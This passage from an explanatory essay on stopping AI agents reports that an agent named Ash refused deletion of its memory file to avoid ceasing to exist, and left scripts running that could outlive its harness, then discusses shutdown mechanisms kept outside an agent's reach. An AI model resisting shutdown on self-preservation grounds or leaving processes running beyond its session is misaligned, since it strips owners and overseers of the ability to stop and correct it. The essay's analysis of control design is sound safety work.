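The rule also has to specify who can stop the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash pressed it to delete its whole memory file. Ash refused, writing that it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent". The outcome was good because the refusal protected the owner's property, but Ash's reason would apply equally to a request from the owner. If Ash had refused because the researcher lacked authority, it would have protected the file just as well, and the owner could still have deleted it.

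Developers should not rely on the agent to follow the rule. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends that they build the mechanisms for stopping an agent outside its reasoning process, where it cannot tamper with them. If the harness and supervisor run under a separate user identity, the agent cannot shut them down, accidentally or deliberately, however much it knows about them.

An accurate record of an agent's parts can even make the agent easier to stop. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that stopping a distributed system requires a reliable record of every process the system has started or handed to other agents. The two scripts Ash left running could have continued after somebody stopped its harness. With a list of everything Ash had started, its owner could have ended the scripts too.
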